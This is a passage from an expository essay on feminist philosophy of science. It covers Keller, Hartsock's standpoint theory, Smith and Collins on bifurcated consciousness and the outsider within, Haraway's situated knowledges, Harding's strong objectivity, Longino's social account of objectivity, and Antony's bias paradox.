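Keller said she was describing beliefs about men and women, and did not claim that men are by nature more objective or that science is intrinsically masculine. She also kept part of the older ideal, since she thought a person must recognise a reality independent of herself to do science, or to love anyone. She objected to treating complete detachment as the mark of a mature mind, because a secure person can relax the boundary between self and world without fear of losing either.

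Keller's evidence was thin. She cited studies from the 1950s in which the psychologist Anne Roe found that scientists had often been loners as children. She also noted that physical scientists scored high on tests of "masculinity", which meant only that their answers differed greatly from women's. She called this literature "admittedly problematic". Even if she was right about why scientists value detachment, people can value a good method for bad reasons. She argued separately that modern physics had made a strict division between observer and observed untenable, but this argument has the same weakness as Dewey's appeal to Heisenberg. Her essay is more persuasive as a warning about credibility. If people associate objectivity with men, they may trust a result because the person reporting it seems suitably detached, even though that is not evidence that the result is correct.

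### Hartsock's debt to Marx

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock went further and argued that women's position could lead to a better understanding of society than men's. *The Feminist Standpoint* (Hartsock, 1983) adapted an idea that began with the German philosopher Hegel, who thought a slave could come to understand slavery better than the master did. Karl Marx, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, applied this idea to factory workers. In the labour market, a worker and an employer appear to exchange work for wages fairly, but on the factory floor, the worker is better placed to discover that the employer gets more out of the day's work than the wages cost.

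Hartsock adopted Marx's assumption that what people do to stay alive shapes what they can understand. She also accepted that a ruling group's view of society may be "both perverse and made real", because the group has the power to arrange other people's lives to fit it. Workers buy and sell too, so the employer's picture of a world of free exchanges describes part of their own lives, and they cannot simply dismiss it as false. They have to develop a better account through analysis and political struggle. Hartsock called the result a standpoint, and chose "feminist standpoint" over "female standpoint" to show that women do not have one automatically.

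Marx had described the worker timidly following the capitalist into the factory. Hartsock continued the scene after work, when the worker strides home ahead of a woman carrying the groceries, the baby and the diapers. Like him, she may work for wages, but she also cooks, cleans and raises children, so she works longer hours, and more of what she produces is for use rather than sale. Her work keeps her in contact with bodily needs that a man can forget about when his shift ends. Hartsock quoted a character in Marilyn French's novel *The Women's Room* who thinks women are saner than men because they have to wash the toilet bowl. Raising a child also teaches a person to give up control gradually, which making a chair doesn't require.

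Like Keller, Hartsock used psychoanalytic theory. She argued that boys who define themselves against their mothers tend to see the world as a set of hostile opposites, an outlook she called "abstract masculinity". She meant her account as a simplified model of institutions, so it need not fit any particular man or woman. She also set aside differences of race and class, as Marx had simplified capitalism to two classes, but admitted that this risked making lesbians and women of colour invisible. Other feminists later accused her of essentialism, the assumption that all women share a common nature or experience.

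Hartsock's argument is strongest on matters close to the work. A woman who runs a household knows how many hours it takes, and an economist who counts only paid labour will miss them. But she doesn't learn from cleaning why wages are higher in one industry than in another, and Hartsock wanted a standpoint on society as a whole. Tanesini, in *Standpoint Then and Now*, adds that people whom an arrangement harms have reason to find out how it works, while those who benefit may have reason not to. This helps to explain who asks the questions, but it is a less reliable guide to who answers them correctly, because people with a grievance may also have reason to exaggerate it.

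### Smith and Collins on living in two worlds

The sociologist Dorothy Smith had reached a similar position almost a decade earlier, starting from her own discipline. Her 1974 article "Women's Perspective as a Radical Critique of Sociology" considered women who had recently entered a field that, as Gullion puts it, reflected how male sociologists understood reality. Smith described these women as having a "bifurcated consciousness". At home they dealt with particular people and their needs, and at work they had to think in abstract categories that covered little of what they did at home.

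Smith saw that many women's jobs consist of moving between these two ways of thinking. Secretaries and nurses, for example, fit people into an institution's categories. A nurse may listen to a patient who has slept badly since her rent went up, and write "insomnia" on the chart. A hospital manager who sees only the chart can easily mistake the category for the whole problem, but the nurse knows what she left out. Doran's *Bifurcated Consciousness, Line of Fault* traces how Smith developed this idea into "institutional ethnography", a method in which researchers start with people's everyday activities and work out how institutions organise them.

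Smith used women's experience as a starting point, not as proof. Munro quotes her later statement that women's standpoint, as she had developed it, "has nothing to do with justifying feminist knowledge". On this view, the nurse's experience gives a researcher good reason to ask what the charts omit, but the researcher still has to investigate.

Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, used the term "outsider within" for someone who sees two worlds without fully belonging to both. Many African American women held this position as domestic workers, the job of almost 60% of those employed in 1940. They raised white families' children and advised their employers, and they saw at close range that these families stayed on top mostly because of the advantages of racism, not superior talent. But they knew that they would never belong to these families.

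The sociologist Judith Rollins, whom Collins cites, worked as a domestic worker for six months for her research. Once, while she was eating lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing. Rollins found being ignored humiliating, but it also let her observe things her employers would probably have hidden from a visitor they regarded as an equal.

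Collins thought Black women in sociology were in a comparable position. Of the 145 Black sociologists who received doctorates between 1945 and 1972, only 21 were women. They could compare the discipline's theories they had learned with their own experiences, and Collins reported that they typically noticed two kinds of fault. One was omission, as when sociologists studied white men and applied the findings to everyone, or when white feminists generalised about "women" without saying which women they meant. The other was distortion. For example, some sociologists attributed Black women's poverty to a lack of ambition, which seemed false to women who had faced discrimination and knew that their mothers and grandmothers had too.

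This is a more specific account of how a social position can help people know something. An outsider within has two descriptions of the same thing and can see where they conflict. Black women outside universities might have seen the same faults, but they lacked the professional authority to challenge them, and the established sociologists had produced the faults. Collins thought that other people could also benefit from such a position, including working-class people, religious and sexual minorities, and even people from privileged backgrounds who had never felt comfortable with what their colleagues took for granted.

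A conflict between experience and theory does not show which of them is wrong. A sociologist's family may be unusual, so she would need evidence about other families before rejecting a general explanation of poverty. Collins allowed for this when she wrote that neither personal experience nor sociological training should be subordinate to the other. She also denied that there was a single Black feminist platform from which to judge whether a thinker was correct.

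### Three claims that people run together

Standpoint theory combines several claims, and a person can accept some without the others. An example from the philosopher Terri Elliott, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, helps to separate them. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a great stack of stairs with no ramp.

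| Claim | What it means at the entrance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is situated | The two people notice different things about the same building | People in different positions notice the same things |
| Some positions have an advantage on some questions | The wheelchair user is more likely to know whom the building keeps out | People who walk know this equally well |
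| A standpoint must be achieved | Wheelchair users compare experiences and come to see the stairs as a decision that architects could have made differently | People reach this understanding simply by being in the position |

The first claim is the easiest to defend, provided it does not mean that everyone in a group thinks alike. According to Tanesini, the idea that most women share any significant beliefs because of their social position appears to be false.

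Whether the second claim holds depends on the question. The wheelchair user has no special insight into whether the roof will leak. Some groups also have a more general advantage, because they have to understand the people who have power over them. Māori in New Zealand, for example, had to learn English to survive colonisation, while English-speaking settlers could manage without learning Māori. But a bilingual Māori person could still be wrong about what the settlers intended. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Alison Wylie treats such advantages as something to investigate case by case, with the best research methods available.

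The third claim, that a standpoint takes work to achieve, answers the complaint that standpoint theorists believe whatever oppressed people say. A woman whose husband beats her may think that she provoked him, or that every marriage is like this. When women compared their experiences and campaigned together in the 1970s, many came to see such violence as a social problem, and researchers began to study its causes. Because a standpoint takes work, people outside the group can help with it, as Marx did for the working class, though he did not belong to it. But if theorists say that any woman who disagrees with them has not yet achieved the standpoint, no woman's testimony could count against their view. They need some independent way to tell whether she has failed to understand her situation or has understood it differently.

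### The two positions Haraway rejected

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway kept much of standpoint theory but denied that there was a single feminist standpoint. The essay began as a commentary on a book by Sandra Harding at a philosophy meeting in San Francisco in March 1987. Lucy Suchman later applied its ideas to the design of computer systems.

Haraway began with a view that had tempted her and other feminists, that science is only a form of rhetoric. According to its strongest advocates, a scientific fact is whatever the winners of an argument have persuaded others to accept. Feminists had found this useful for showing that hostile scientific claims about women were products of history and therefore open to challenge. But it undermines their own claims just as much, because if every statement about the world is only a bid for power, so is the statement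 that a medical theory harms women. Haraway complained that the view had also given feminists "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics" and a reason to stop repairing their own cars.

She also rejected disembodied objectivity, the idea of a knower who sees everything and has no position, which she called the "god trick". She remarked that practising scientists do not follow this textbook doctrine, and that the people who truly believe it are non-scientists, including "a few very trusting philosophers". She still thought the doctrine did harm, because it lets some people, typically white men, describe everyone else while leaving themselves out.

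Haraway wanted to recognise that all claims to knowledge, and the people who make them, are products of history. She also wanted "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world", a world that people could at least partly share. She admitted that these aims are in tension, and thought feminists needed both.

### The argument from vision

Many feminists distrusted sight as a metaphor for knowledge because it suggests a viewer who stands apart from what he looks at. Haraway took up the metaphor again and asked how seeing works. One of her examples was a book celebrating the centenary of the National Geographic Society. One chapter had colour photographs of the outer planets, and the next had pictures of immune cells fighting viruses. Technicians had assembled the planet photographs from digital signals sent across space and enhanced their colours, and the cell pictures came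 from electron microscopes, which use radiation no human eye can detect. Yet readers seemed to be looking at what was simply there.

Unaided eyes are selective too. While walking her dogs, Haraway wondered how the world looks to an animal with few cells for seeing colour and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. The compound eyes of insects and the cameras on spy satellites give other views. Each of these systems picks up some things and misses others, and each actively organises what it receives. Since all seeing depends on some particular equipment, Haraway concluded that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". She defined feminist objectivity as "situated knowledges", and Harding (1993) began her own account of "strong objectivity" with this definition in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*.

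These examples are a good answer to anyone who treats a photograph as a view without a viewer, but they are less damaging to Williams. Scientists know how a dog's eyes differ from a human's because they have an account of light and nerve cells that relies on neither the dog's way of seeing nor the human's. Williams wanted the absolute conception to supply this kind of explanation. Haraway could reply that the scientists used particular instruments to work out this account, but Williams never denied that.

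### Why relativism is also a god trick

Haraway rejected both the view from nowhere and relativism, the claim that every view is as good as any other. She called relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Anyone who says that all positions are equal is judging all of them, and so must claim to have surveyed them from somewhere outside them. The relativist also escapes criticism in the same way as the person who claims to have no position, because neither has to explain why they looked from one place rather than another.

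For Haraway, an irresponsible claim was one that nobody could call to account. People who admit that their view is partial help others find its faults. Suppose health officials map a disease using hospital records. If they disclose this, a critic can point out that people who live far from a hospital, or cannot afford one, will be missing, and ask the officials to look for them. If the officials instead present the map simply as the distribution of the disease, the critic has no obvious place to start.

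This openness makes accountability possible but does not guarantee it. Officials could state exactly where their data came from and then ignore every complaint. Openness is also unnecessary for some claims. Anyone with enough training can check an anonymous mathematical proof, because the proof contains everything needed to check it. Haraway's argument applies best when readers cannot repeat the work themselves and somebody will act on the result.

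### No innocent positions

Haraway agreed with Hartsock and Collins that there is good reason to trust views from below. People who have been ignored or silenced know something about how this happens, and so have "a decent chance to be on to the god trick". But she warned that their standpoints are not "innocent", meaning that they need as much criticism and interpretation as anyone else's. Seeing from below takes skill, even for people in that position. She also warned privileged scholars against romanticising the less powerful or claiming to see on their behalf.

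Haraway based this warning on her view that no one is simply "a woman" or "a colonised person". Each of us occupies several positions, which may conflict, and occupying a position is not enough to understand it fully. A woman who manages a factory may know much about how men overlook her but little about how she overlooks the cleaners. Haraway thought these divisions make knowledge possible, because no self is complete and so a person can join with others and see some of what they see without claiming to be them. She also noted that oppressed people may want the master's position for themselves, and that revolutions in science and society have not always set people free.

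Haraway's argument gives views from below less of an advantage than Hartsock had claimed for them. Haraway gave reasons to seek out these views and expect to learn from them, but no general reason to prefer them when they conflict with other evidence. She also offered no rule for deciding between two oppressed groups that disagree, though her account suggests that they should question each other.

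### The object as an agent

In the last part of the essay, Haraway wrote about the things that people study. She thought that Western science had usually treated them as passive raw material, and she wanted researchers to picture them as agents. This is easy to accept in the social sciences, because the people a sociologist interviews have their own ideas about the study and may change their behaviour in response. Haraway extended the idea to everything else, comparing the world to Coyote, the trickster in Native American stories of the Southwest, who will fool people however carefully they deal with him.

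Haraway's best example came from the study of apes and monkeys. In the years before she wrote, primatologists, many of them women, had developed new accounts that described female animals as active in every respect, where earlier biologists had described them as largely passive. Haraway valued these accounts, without claiming they were simply true, because they treated the animals' bodies as more than a resource for somebody else's theory and made it much harder to argue that biology fixes what females can do.

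On a modest reading of Haraway's proposal, the world can surprise people and upset their theories, which any experimenter would accept. This reading fits her wish for faithful accounts and explains how scientists can be wrong by more than their own standards. But she also invited a bolder reading, writing that "objects" do not exist as such before people draw boundaries around them and that she was not recommending a version of realism. Biologists had to decide where to draw the line between one species and another, but the animals were alive and breeding before anybody classified them. Haraway needs something like this fact to explain how the animals can resist a bad classification, because calling them agents does not explain it by itself.

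### From where people look to where findings hold

Although all seeing is from somewhere, a finding may still hold outside the place it came from. If a heart drug works in a trial that included only men, doctors cannot tell from the makeup of the trial alone whether the drug will work for women. Concluding either that it will or that it won't requires an assumption about whether the relevant parts of the body function in the same way in both sexes, and only further evidence can show whether that assumption is right.

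Haraway wanted people to be able to translate knowledge, at least partly, between very different communities. She objected to universal claims when one group forces its own language on the rest. When she wrote that "partiality and not universality is the condition of being heard", she was describing what people must admit about themselves before others should listen to them, not how widely their findings apply.

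Her argument establishes that every observer uses a body or instrument in some position, and that readers lose useful information when an author hides this. No one can therefore claim authority on the grounds of having no position. A critic who says that an observer's position distorted a particular result needs to show that someone in another position would have obtained a different one, as astronomers did when they worked out the personal equation. A critic who prefers the view from below needs evidence that it is better on the question at hand. Anyone who rejects the absolute conception needs to show that people cannot make their descriptions any less dependent on perspective, which does not follow from the fact that they always start from one.

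According to Kukla (2008), standpoint theorists hold that different positions give people different access to objective truths. For example, a wheelchair user discovers first that a ramp is missing, but anyone who looks will see that it is missing.

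## Feminist replacements for neutral objectivity, from 1990

In the early 1990s two American philosophers proposed ways to organise research so that it would catch more of what most researchers overlook, without relying on the right person happening to come along. A wheelchair user, for example, may be the first to notice that a ramp is missing. Helen Longino set out conditions for a scientific community in her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*. In a 1991 book and a 1993 essay, Sandra Harding developed "strong objectivity", the demand that researchers examine their own background assumptions as critically as their data. Both philosophers kept the word "objectivity" but did not think it required researchers to be neutral.

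### Why Harding found the usual standard too weak

Scientists often check a result by having others repeat the experiment. If the first researcher's hopes influenced the result, someone with different hopes will probably get a different one. Harding agreed that this works fairly well against values that differ between researchers. But repetition cannot expose an assumption they all share, because each new team makes it too.

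*Feminist Philosophy of Science* (Bueter 2024) describes an example from medicine. Researchers used to run most clinical trials on men only and apply the results to everyone. Doctors treated men's symptoms of a heart attack as the standard, called women's different symptoms "atypical", and often missed heart attacks in women. If a second hospital had repeated one of those trials, also on men, it would have confirmed the result and left the mistake in place. A 1993 US law made funding for clinical trials conditional on including women.

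Harding thought the usual standard, which she called weak objectivity, removes only the values that differ among the people whom scientists accept as competent critics. If that group excludes all women and all African Americans, its members are unlikely to notice assumptions that benefit them. She also objected that the standard requires researchers to get rid of every social value, because she thought some values had improved research. Biologists and social scientists with openly feminist aims had found errors that their supposedly neutral colleagues had missed for decades.

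Many of these scientists believed they were being more careful than their colleagues. Harding called this view "spontaneous feminist empiricism" and thought it was only part of the explanation, since researchers who share an assumption will preserve it however careful they are. Feminist empiricists compared the women's movement to the boy who says that the emperor has no clothes. Harding liked the comparison, but she wanted the search for shared assumptions to be part of good method, so that scientists would not have to wait for a social movement to expose them.

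### Starting from marginalised lives

Harding's procedure begins with the choice of a question. Researchers usually take their questions from their discipline or the institutions that fund it. She asked them to look instead at the daily lives of people those institutions disadvantage, and to find something there that needs explaining. They then investigate the institutions, where much of the explanation is likely to be.

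Harding took an example from Dorothy Smith. A researcher who starts from women's lives will notice that women do most of the work of caring for people's homes and bodies, including the bodies of children, the old and the sick. The better women do this work, the less men notice that it is work. The researcher can then ask why it falls to women, and how this affects the economy, the state and the schools. A woman who cares for her father at home may not know the answers, which could depend on pension rules or employers' schedules. Harding wrote that marginalised lives provide the problems for research, "not the solutions".

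This explains why Harding thought anyone could follow the procedure. Hegel wrote about masters and slaves without being a slave, and John Stuart Mill wrote about women's subjection without being a woman. She expected men to produce feminist research too, though she thought they would have to listen to women, learn their history and examine their own part in the arrangements they studied. Researchers also have to start from many lives, because women's interests conflict. A professor who hires a cleaner and the woman who cleans for her will raise different questions about housework.

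The other half of strong objectivity is what Harding called "strong reflexivity". Researchers should look for the causes of their own beliefs, as they do for the things they study. Beliefs that nearly everybody holds can act as evidence at every stage of research, from choosing a problem to deciding to stop collecting data. A team studying heart attacks would therefore ask how doctors came to regard certain symptoms as typical, and whose symptoms they had in mind.

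Harding considered whether scientists could add all this to their methods and keep neutrality as the goal. She objected that this would make it seem that results can escape history and that only false beliefs have social causes. Neither objection is decisive, because people can be guided by an ideal they will never reach, as Nagel was, and someone who admits that a belief has social causes can still try to make it depend less on them.

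A change in the study of monkeys and apes shows that ordinary scientific method can reduce bias. Field observers used to write down whatever caught their attention, which was often males fighting. In 1974 the primatologist Jeanne Altmann criticised this practice and recommended, among other things, watching a chosen animal for a fixed time and recording specified actions. Observers of any political opinion can follow this rule, and it leaves less room for their expectations to affect what they record. Harding could reply that somebody first had to suspect that the old notes left things out. Researchers also still have to decide which animals and actions to watch.

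### Harding's new scientists

In *After Mr. Nowhere*, Harding (2015) asked what sort of person should replace the ideal scientist who sees everything from no particular place. Daston and Galison had argued that new ways of observing nature bring new ideals of the scientist's character, and Harding thought political movements had also brought new ideals.

One of Harding's ideals is a person with divided loyalties, like the women sociologists whom Smith and Collins had described. Such a person can treat the conflict as a private difficulty or use it to find questions that established theories leave out. Harding recommended using it, and thought people would need help from others in the same position.

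Another ideal is the researcher who deliberately chooses her relationship to the people she studies. Harding used Alison Wylie's account of archaeologists who work on the remains of Indigenous peoples as an example. At a minimum, these archaeologists consult the living descendants and get their consent. Some also give something back, such as training or help dealing with governments. The most ambitious share control with the descendants over what to investigate and how, which alarmed many archaeologists at first. Harding admitted that aid organisations have sometimes adopted the language of participation without giving up any power. She also warned that a community's traditions may be sexist, so handing over control does not guarantee fair treatment for everyone in it.

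Harding's last ideal is a community that knows things together. She described a delegate from a low-lying Pacific island who asks the United Nations to act on rising seas. The delegate draws on both the islanders' knowledge of their coast and what he has learned about negotiating, a combination that neither the islanders nor the officials have. Her other example, the Guatemalan activist Rigoberta Menchú, is more troublesome. Menchú described some injuries to relatives and neighbours as her own. Harding accepted the explanation that, for Menchú, whatever happened to her community also happened to her. That may clear Menchú of lying, but a historian or a court still needs to know who was injured, and must distinguish between individuals to find out.

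In the same essay Harding said that strong objectivity preserves the core of the older idea, fairness to the evidence and to one's severest critics. She also claimed, more boldly, that it requires the guidance of social justice values. As support she pointed out that guns hit their targets even though nationalists designed them, and that drugs can work even though their makers wanted to get rich. These examples show that a researcher's values need not spoil the result, but not that research needs any particular values. They suggest that reliability depends more on whether somebody has tested the gun or the drug.

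### Longino on data and background assumptions

Longino began from the gap between evidence and theory that Duhem had described. She argued that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, the beliefs people use to decide what the data are evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives an example. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. Sixteenth-century astronomers saw no shift. Those who thought the Earth stood still took this as evidence for their view, while their opponents took it as evidence that the stars were extremely far away.

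Both sides in that dispute knew what they disagreed about, but Longino was more concerned with assumptions that nobody has noticed. She and the biologist Ruth Doell analysed a debate about how early humans came to use tools. The older theory, "man the hunter", held that men developed tools for hunting large animals and so drove human evolution. In the 1970s some anthropologists proposed "woman the gatherer" instead. They argued that pregnancy and feeding children put women under greater nutritional stress, and that women invented tools to gather, prepare and store food.

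Bueter notes that the two camps partly relied on different objects, since supporters of the gatherer theory paid more attention to wooden tools. But they could also interpret the same chipped stone differently. An archaeologist who assumes that hunting was the decisive activity will see a tool for butchering an animal, while one who assumes that gathering was will see a tool for cutting up plants. Each can then count the stone as evidence for the theory that suggested the reading. The arrival of the gatherer theory revealed that the hunter theory had depended on an assumption about the sexes, which had been hard to see without a rival. Longino was not trying to show that the gatherer theory was better.

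More evidence helps, but interpreting it requires new assumptions. Wear on the edge of the stone may show whether somebody used it on meat or on plants, but not whether that person was a man. Both theories also rested on the assumption that early humans divided work between the sexes much as people do in modern stereotypes. Archaeologists have since found women buried with what look like hunting tools. Bueter points out that a defender of the old view could say that these women were the wives of important hunters, or rare exceptions. But archaeologists who accept a spear in a man's grave as a sign that he hunted need a reason to interpret the same spear differently in a woman's grave. Background assumptions therefore make the question harder to settle, but they don't justify keeping one's first answer regardless of the evidence.

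### Four conditions for an objective community

Individuals are bad at finding assumptions they do not know they have, so Longino made objectivity a property of communities. A community is more objective the better its members criticise one another's assumptions and change their minds in response. She gave four conditions for this:

- There are recognised venues for criticism, such as journals, conferences and peer review.
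- The community takes up criticism, so that its beliefs can change as a result.
- Members share some public standards by which to judge theories and objections.
- Members have equal intellectual authority, "tempered" only by differences in their qualifications.

Suppose the editors of an archaeology journal believe that men made the early stone tools, and a researcher submits an article arguing that women made many of them. The journal meets the condition on venues if it publishes work that challenges its earlier articles and gives the researchers whose work is challenged space to reply. It fails the condition on uptake if it prints her article but nobody answers it and later contributors ignore it. Contributors who disagree with her have to say where she is wrong or stop relying on the claim she disputed.

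To have that argument, she and her critics need some shared standards. They might all accept that a theory has to fit the finds and must not contradict itself. Equality of authority means the editors judge her objection on its merits and not by her sex, age or university. Because the equality is tempered, a reader who knows nothing about dating bones does not get an equal say about a skeleton's age.

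The condition on standards is harder to meet than it looks. Thomas Kuhn listed qualities that scientists look for in a theory, including simplicity and agreement with other accepted theories. Longino thought such lists depend on what people want from their research. In a field full of sexist theories, agreement with them is a poor reason to accept a new one, so a feminist may have reason to prefer novelty. Researchers also kept women out of clinical trials partly because hormonal changes would complicate the results, and anyone interested in women's health will value a theory that allows for differences between people. But if groups pick their own standards, they may have no way to convince each other. Bueter would let standards vary, as long as they too are open to criticism and the groups agree on how to conduct the discussion.

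The journal could meet all four conditions and still receive no objection to the claim that men hunted and women gathered, if every reader believes it. Longino therefore wanted communities whose members have different values and outlooks, because people tend to notice an assumption when they do not share it. She accepted that assumptions shared by a whole culture would still survive. Harding found the same weakness in the practice of repeating experiments. Longino hoped to reduce it by bringing in people who disagree, and Harding by telling researchers where to look.

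### What "S knows that p" leaves out

Philosophers in the English-speaking world often study knowledge by asking what must be true for a person, S, to know some fact, p. In a typical example, "Susan knows that the door is open", it does not matter who Susan is, because anyone who looked at the door would know the same thing in the same way. In *Taking Subjectivity into Account*, an essay in the same 1993 collection as Harding's, the philosopher Lorraine Code examined what this approach leaves out.

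Code accepted that philosophers might find a definition of knowledge that works for facts about doors, but thought they would learn little from it about other kinds of knowledge. Suppose Susan knows her manager is harassing her. Her colleagues cannot check this just by looking, since they may never have been alone with him. What she can find out depends on her position, and whether anyone believes her may depend on her standing in the firm. Code also noticed that philosophers seldom discussed how one person knows another. Some appealed to what "any normal individual" would believe, which she thought usually meant someone like themselves.

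Code's main example was Philippe Rushton, a psychologist in Canada who claimed to have shown that racial groups differ in intelligence and respect for the law, with Black people ranking lowest. By presenting these claims as neutral science, Rushton could say that he answered only to the facts. Code argued that researchers are accountable to their community as well as to the evidence, because they choose what to study, select the evidence and accept money for the work. She also pointed out that nineteenth-century scientists had produced similar "proofs" of racial and sexual inferiority just when movements for equality were gaining strength.

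This history is a good reason to examine Rushton's work closely, but it cannot show that his claims are false. To show that, critics have to find faults in his data or reasoning, and Code noted that some of his inferences were elementary fallacies. She accepted that questions about the inquirer rarely settle whether a claim is true. She also insisted that diseases, earthquakes and racism exist regardless of what anyone wishes, and that people who want to change their circumstances need accurate accounts of them.

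Quill Kukla defines objectivity, in the broadest sense, as accountability to the real, and holds that people can have it without all being able to see the same things. For example, a radiologist may recognise a tumour in a shadow that means nothing to the patient. Her judgement depends on her training, but a biopsy can prove her wrong. If she let only other radiologists' opinions count against her, she would be accountable only to her profession. The definition helps less when no test like a biopsy exists, as when people disagree about whether a workplace is fair. They then have to rely more on the kind of criticism that Longino described.

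### Does any position have an advantage?

Harding and Longino both wanted more kinds of people in science, but for different reasons. Harding believed that some social positions are better starting points than others, and that a fully critical study of scientists is possible only from the perspective of people those scientists have marginalised. Longino gave no group a general advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objected that standpoint theorists cannot identify the best standpoint without circular reasoning. To know which groups see society most clearly, they would already need a correct account of society, which the better standpoint was supposed to provide.

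Her objection works against the claim that women or workers understand society as a whole better than others do, but it works less well against limited claims. The encyclopedia gives the example of car mechanics, who know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. An owner can confirm this without being a mechanic, by seeing whether the car starts. Similarly, a researcher could test whether domestic workers predict their employers' behaviour better than the employers predict theirs.

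Most standpoint theorists now make only limited claims of this kind. The encyclopedia says they gave up the search for a single feminist standpoint, partly because Black, lesbian and postcolonial feminists had shown how much women's positions differ. It also reports Wylie's view that feminist philosophers agree that members of a social group do not all think alike and that no standpoint is automatically better. Feminist empiricists such as Longino, who trace knowledge to experience, now stress that all knowers are situated and that facts and values affect each other. The entry concludes that it is getting harder to say what the two schools disagree about.

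The philosopher Kristen Intemann has proposed merging feminist empiricism and standpoint theory under the name "feminist standpoint empiricism". Bueter supports a merger and discusses the two disagreements that Intemann thought remained. One is whether a community needs people with different values or people from different backgrounds. Bueter sees no reason to choose. One sociologist may doubt that economic inequality is natural because she believes in equality, and another because she grew up poor and saw that hard work did not help. But background is not a reliable guide to values. Two gay people who have faced the same prejudice may disagree about whether gay couples should adopt children.

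The other disagreement is about the role of values. Intemann argues that feminist values are better justified than sexist ones, so scientists may use them as reasons. Bueter thinks their role is to help people notice assumptions. She shares Intemann's values, but thinks that nobody has yet justified them in a way that would persuade people who reject them, and that those people would distrust research that relied on these values. Her view faces a difficulty that Dan Hicks raised for Longino. If a variety of values is useful in itself, the archaeology journal seems to need some racists. Bueter would exclude anyone who cannot take part in good faith in a discussion among equals. That rules out both a reviewer who openly dismisses Black colleagues and one who follows the rules but privately refuses to regard them as equals, though the editors may find the second hard to recognise.

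Bueter adds that including people is not enough if nobody listens to them. Raising the share of women among primatologists from 5% to 50% could make little difference if their colleagues still belittled feminist criticism and seldom cited women's work. A field can also benefit from a few outsiders' ideas while keeping them in badly paid temporary jobs. Bueter suggests that scientists should give members of marginalised groups more credibility than they otherwise would, to make up for prejudice. This is in tension with Longino's equality of authority, although it would restore equality if people knew how large the prejudice was. They usually don't know, so they may correct too much or too little. A journal could reduce this guesswork by hiding authors' names from reviewers, but then the reviewers could not give marginalised authors extra credibility.

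## Objections to the feminist accounts, and replies

We can give people extra credibility to compensate for prejudice, as Bueter suggests, only if we can tell a prejudiced judgement from a sound one. The American philosopher Louise Antony argued in 1993 that feminists had made this difference hard to explain. They criticised male scientists for being biased, but they also held that nobody can be free of bias. If everybody sees the world from a partial perspective, it is unclear what a man does wrong by describing it from his own. Antony called this problem the "bias paradox".

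### Good and bad biases

A critic could fault the man for not mentioning his own position. But feminists also said he was wrong about women, and that claim seems to require a less biased account to compare his with.

Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, answered that bias is not a fault in itself. By "bias" she means any tendency to lean one way, such as taking some possibilities more seriously than others. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, she argued that people could learn almost nothing without such tendencies, because any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. For instance, we prefer simple hypotheses before we have looked at the evidence. Children master the grammar of their language by age four from whatever speech they happen to hear. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by supposing that they are born able to consider only certain kinds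 of grammar.

Antony thinks that the same tendency can produce good biases in some surroundings and bad ones in others. People readily treat the members of a group as if they shared a hidden nature. In one experiment, children who heard that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" were much more likely to expect the same of others than children who heard that she eats carrots whenever she can. Adults agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although Antony says only a tiny fraction do. This tendency is useful to someone walking through long grass, but it does harm when people hear of a few terrorists who are Muslims and conclude that Muslims in general are dangerous.

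Injustice can also make a generalisation true. Someone might say that Harvard has few women scientists because women want to be mothers. Antony accepts that surveys support the claim about what women want. But using that claim as an explanation suggests that the preference is part of women's nature, and draws attention away from the arrangements that force women, but not men, to choose between children and a career.

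This is a good answer to the paradox. Everyone has biases, but only some lead people to false beliefs in their circumstances, and the male scientist's did. We then need evidence to tell which biases are harmful. Anyone can settle the question about ticks by testing a few hundred of them. A dispute about Harvard is harder to settle because the people whose biases are in question also have to judge the evidence.

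Antony therefore wants to keep objectivity as an ideal, but applies it to inquirers' interests. On her account, an inquiry is more objective the less its inquirers care about the result. Tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking, and Ohio's secretary of state should not have had charge of election policy in 2004 while he was honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign there. Since few people are indifferent to everything, Antony would bring in inquirers with competing interests, whereas she reads Longino as asking for a variety of beliefs. Five scientists at a tobacco company may hold five different theories of cancer, but all of them will suffer if smoking turns out to be the cause.

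Scheman (2013) reads Antony as saying that the theory of knowledge comes before politics. On this reading, the usual methods of science are good ones for everybody, and the political task is to make sure that powerful people follow them, use the results defensibly, and let others learn the methods. This view is closer to the traditional ideal than many feminist accounts are.

The philosopher Kristina Rolin proposed a different solution in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rolin thought the paradox depends on a hidden assumption that ranking perspectives requires a standard that does not itself come from a perspective. She replaced it with the philosopher Michael Williams's idea that in any discussion people are entitled to take some beliefs for granted until somebody gives a reason to doubt them. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a trial on men gives a misleading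 picture of heart disease in women. Both accept the patients' recorded ages and dates of death, so they can use these to settle the matter. If a third doctor shows that the hospital recorded the ages carelessly, they can check the ages against something else they all accept. Neither step requires a standard from outside every perspective. But Harding thought that the beliefs everyone takes for granted are the most likely to hide a bias, and although Rolin's account allows anyone to challenge such a belief, it does not ensure that someone will.

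Engqvist (2020), in *Bias Paradox*, denies that standpoint theories contradict themselves. This is plausible because some partial accounts are better than others. Every map leaves something out, but a map that puts a bridge in the wrong place is worse than one that omits the footpaths. The paradox therefore does not refute the feminists, though they still need to explain how they distinguish a distorted account from one that is only incomplete.

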